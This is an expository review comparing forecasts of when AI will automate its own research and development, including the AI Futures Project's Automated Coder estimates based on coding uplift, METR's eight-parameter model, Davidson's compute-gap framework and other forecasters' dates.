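The first column follows Amdahl's law. The values in the other columns are higher because people can substitute cheap tasks for expensive ones. For example, a researcher whose experiments are almost free can run a hundred of them instead of carefully choosing one. In every column, output stays finite until the last task is automated, and most of the gain comes near the end. All the values are upper limits because real machines cost money and take time.

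*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates how long this last stretch might take. Davidson assumes that tasks can be ranked by how much effective compute it takes to train an AI system to do them. His central guess is that training a system to do all cognitive tasks takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one to do 20% of them, weighted by economic value. Effective compute grows about 16-fold a year in Whitfill and colleagues' model, so crossing this gap would take about 3.3 years. At the nearly 100-fold annual growth that a four-month doubling time implies in their model, it would take about two years. Davidson also accounts for AI that can do some of the tasks speeding up the research needed for the rest. The size of the gap is the weakest part of his model because nobody has measured it.

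In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) also rank tasks, but by complexity, and assume that machines can do more complex tasks as computing power grows. If complexity has a maximum, machines eventually do every task, after 20 years in one scenario and five in a faster one. If there are always more complex tasks, some work is always left for people. Under either assumption, wages can rise for a while because people are scarce in the tasks that only they can do, but they collapse if machines take over those tasks faster than the economy builds the capital that makes the remaining workers productive.

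Nobody knows how hard the hardest tasks in the economy are, so whether task difficulty has a maximum or a long tail is an assumption. It has little effect on estimates for the first 80% of tasks but a large effect on estimates for the last few.

### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, forecasts when AI will be able to automate its own development. Its first milestone is the "Automated Coder", which arrives when the leading AI company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is easier to reach than full automation, since a company could prefer AI to its engineers even if the engineers still did some tasks better.

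The group's original model used METR's time horizon to predict the date. This required guessing which horizon would be long enough and whether growth would be faster than exponential. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing only the parameter for faster-than-exponential growth could move the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

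In August 2026 the AI Futures Project therefore added two other ways to estimate the date. One uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which the forecasters trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1.

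Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, puts present uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus 1 at five months, and the uplift needed for an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings. This table, calculated from the simple version of the model, shows how much the date depends on each input:

| Inputs | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
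|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's estimates | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 32 needed instead of 20 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 instead of 2 | 44 months | April 2030 |

The figure of 1.04 comes from a METR experiment, and Kokotajlo regards it as roughly a lower bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the true speed-up was probably larger, because some developers who expected AI to help declined to take part or held back the tasks it would have helped with most. At the other extreme, if Anthropic employees' true coding uplift were the 12-fold gain they reported in October, only 0.8 doublings would remain, and the Automated Coder would arrive in early 2027. METR considers those self-reports very weak evidence. The largest uncertainty in this forecast is therefore how useful AI is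 today.

The doubling time also relies on the opinions of Anthropic's employees. The uplift they reported rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026, so uplift minus 1 doubled about every two months. The AI Futures Project adjusts this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above the trend, and Kokotajlo lengthens it to five months, deferring to colleagues who expect slower growth. But the two surveys aren't comparable, because the 2025 figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users, while the 2026 figure is a geometric mean, which a few very high answers can raise.

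All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo takes as a reason for slightly more confidence. This is fairly weak evidence, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views, and one of them, Eli Lifland, looked at the simple model's results before finalising his uplift estimates.

The forecasters adjust the model's results using their own judgement. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. An earlier model gave December 2028 for a similar but slightly harder milestone. Lifland moved that date to 2030, which he now thinks was closer to the truth. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gives a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, which he lowers to 60%.

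The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and the August update moved the group's dates slightly earlier. Five days after METR published its study of Anthropic, the AI Futures Project released another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. Since August, the group has made its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible, so a government ban or a voluntary pause would delay the actual dates without proving the forecasts wrong.

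The AI Futures Project also compares events with *AI 2027* and estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. These percentages combine very different measures. An earlier assessment gave an overall figure of 65%, but Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level and that the overall figure mainly reflected measures such as test scores and data-centre construction. Revenue was at 80%, and a reply from the scenario's side says that it has since passed the prediction. Uplift is the measure closest to what the Automated Coder requires, so the overall figure probably makes *AI 2027* look more accurate on automation than it has been.

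### METR's simpler model

Kwa built METR's model in about 15 hours as a simpler and deliberately cautious alternative. It has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model, and doesn't use the time horizon. Its two equations describe how research improves AI and how better AI takes over research:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−v(ln(C × S) − ln E))).

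S is the efficiency of AI software, C is compute, L is the number of human researchers, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so each of those gets L/(1 − f) of their labour. The constants α and ζ measure how much labour and compute contribute to research. Here β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find, not the slope of a success curve. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v measures how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows.

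Kwa assumes that AI could do 25% to 50% of AI research tasks in January 2026. Moving from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute, depending on v. The median simulation reaches 99% in 2032. The results depend most on v and β, and Kwa finds that both would have to be unfavourable to delay 99% automation past 2036. He describes the inputs as educated guesses, and the model can't be tested against past data because AI automated so little research before 2025.

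In their simplest forms, the two models use the same curve. Under Amdahl's law, uplift is 1/(1 − f), where f is the automated share of research, so uplift minus 1 is f/(1 − f), the odds that a given piece of research is automated. The AI Futures Project assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially, which means that the automated share follows a logistic curve, as METR also assumes. Uplift is 20 at 95% automation and 100 at 99%.

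This makes it possible to compare the inputs directly. METR's starting values for growth, fivefold a year in efficiency and 2.6-fold in compute, make effective compute grow 13-fold a year. With a middling value of v, the odds of automation then double about every nine months. Across METR's range of values for v, the doubling time runs from 4.9 to 13.6 months, so Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end. If the pace stayed constant, the two sets of inputs would give these dates:

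| Inputs | Uplift of 20 (95% automated) | Uplift of 100 (99% automated) |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | May 2028 | May 2029 |
| Middle of METR's ranges | October 2029 | August 2031 |

May 2028 and August 2031 are about three years apart. One year of the difference comes from using METR's stricter milestone with Kokotajlo's inputs, and the rest comes from METR's lower starting point and slower pace. METR's full model gives an even later date, mainly because growth in staff and compute slows from 2029 and improvements become harder to find. The comparison is approximate because Kokotajlo's uplift covers only coding, while METR's model covers all AI research.

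The models also differ on whether AI research is ever fully automated. In METR's model, AI approaches full automation but never reaches it. The AI Futures Project's curve would level off at 105% of coding tasks, so it passes 100% on a definite date. The Project's model also allows some substitution between tasks, with an elasticity of about one-third, while METR's allows none. Both choices make AI's effect stronger in the AI Futures Project's model, especially near full automation. Economic models differ on the same two assumptions, and current data can't show which are right.

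The odds of success for OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours doubled every 4.6 months, close to Kokotajlo's figure, but their 80% horizon seems to have grown much more slowly. Kokotajlo's pace is therefore easier to defend for work that people check than for work they leave entirely to AI.

### Faster and slower forecasts

Other forecasters use different milestones, so their dates can't be ranked on a single scale.

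| Forecast | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 |
| METR, February 2026 | 99% of AI research tasks | Median of 2032 |
| Redwood Research, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | A little under 30% by the end of 2028 |
| Mertens and colleagues, July 2026 | 88% to 97% success on written tasks | 2030, if recent trends continue |

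METR's study of Anthropic led several people to shorten their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi criticises them for not doing so months earlier, but he disagrees with the AI Futures Project about 2027, putting the chance of an AI system that can fully automate AI research that year at somewhat under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He quotes a faster estimate by Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's figures on how much of its research Claude leads. On that trend, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might come close to full automation by the end of that year. Leading a project under human supervision is easier than doing every task in it, so the estimate for full automation assumes that the trend continues through the hardest tasks.

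Naam, the clearest critic of the fast forecasts, accepts that a 100-fold gap between tests and work is about seven doublings, which would take two years at 3.6 months each. So his main argument for slower progress is that the horizon is growing more slowly at work than on tests. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If they are right, progress should slow when spending does, and a forecast that assumes AI will keep speeding up its own development will be too early.

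Mertens and colleagues describe their projections as less extreme than *AI 2027*, and think governments have time to prepare. Even at the high success rates they project for 2030, someone would still have to check the work in any job where errors have serious consequences. A forecast for AI research applies to these jobs only if they face the same bottlenecks. For example, an AI company can run thousands of programming experiments and discard the failures, but a hospital can't do that with its patients' discharge notes.
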